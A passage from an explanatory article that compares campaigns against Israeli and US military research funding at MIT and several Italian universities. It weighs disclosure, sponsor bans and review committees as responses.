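| Case | Demand | Who decided | Result | Did a grant end? |
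|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2024 | End all grants from Israel's defense ministry | Administration | Refused | No |
| Buehler at MIT, 2025 | Give up one grant | The professor | Withdrew | Yes |
| Turin, 2024 | Stay out of the joint call | Academic senate | Agreed | No |
| Scuola Normale, 2024 | Oppose the joint call | Academic senate | Asked the ministry to reconsider | No |
| Sapienza, 2024 | Boycott Israeli partners | Academic senate | Refused | No |

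Turin's senate had an easier decision than MIT's administration because nobody at Turin had yet won money under the call. Staying out canceled no one's salary, though it took an opportunity away from researchers who might have wanted to apply. The campaign in Italy continued, and in July 2025 the University of Pisa's senate ended its agreements with two Israeli universities.

### Comparing the demands

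Disclosure is the mildest demand because it leaves professors free to take the money. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, has called on universities to reveal how much Pentagon-funded research they do and how much of it is classified, and then to debate it. Even people who favor military research could accept this. Yet the MIT campaigners lost most on disclosure, since they had access to less information in late 2025 than when they began.

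Ending one sponsor's grants affects few researchers, and a university can clearly accept or refuse the demand. But the university must then judge a particular government's conduct, which is why MIT's critics and defenders argued about Russia and Saudi Arabia as much as about algorithms. A ban on all military research would avoid singling out one country, but at MIT it would also cover the US Defense Department's much larger funding. The coalition also criticized MIT's links with American arms companies, but its draft agreement was much narrower than the halt to weapons research that MIT students demanded in 1969.

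A review committee could apply the same standards to every sponsor, using a model MIT already had. In 2020, a faculty committee there proposed "red lights" that should stop a gift or project, including a partner's direct involvement in gross violations of human rights. MIT never formally adopted the report, and according to the protester's column, an administrator told student negotiators that it probably wouldn't apply because of the "nuance of the situation". MIT does give projects with Saudi and Chinese funders an extra review.

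Such a committee would still have to decide what counts as a gross violation while the facts of the war are disputed. If it applied its standards consistently, it might also have to examine the US military, which few American universities would want to do.

### What earlier disclosure could have changed

MIT's old lists revealed its sponsors only after the awards had begun. By the time students read them, graduate workers depended on the grants and professors had made commitments. A university could instead publish a short notice before accepting an award, giving the amount, every organization the money passes through, why the sponsor wants the work, and any limits on publication.

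Such a notice for the coreset project would have established early on that American money was coming through the Israeli ministry, and students could have read it before joining. MIT's records show the budget growing by $100,000 at a time, so there were probably later chances to reconsider as well.

The sponsor's reason for funding the work has to be stated plainly. Inside Higher Ed reports that the University of South Florida announced a $5 million Defense Department grant for AI research by saying it would "benefit society at large", although the work included "recognizing legitimate targets". A student who read only the first phrase before joining would have had little idea what the project involved.

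Disclosure wouldn't have satisfied everyone. The protesters wrote in their email that taking the Israeli military's money was wrong even for research on climate or Alzheimer's disease. Disclosure could also have exposed Rus to hostility sooner. A university can reduce that risk by naming the department and the approving official instead of the professor, but in a specialized field the project's title will often reveal who leads it.
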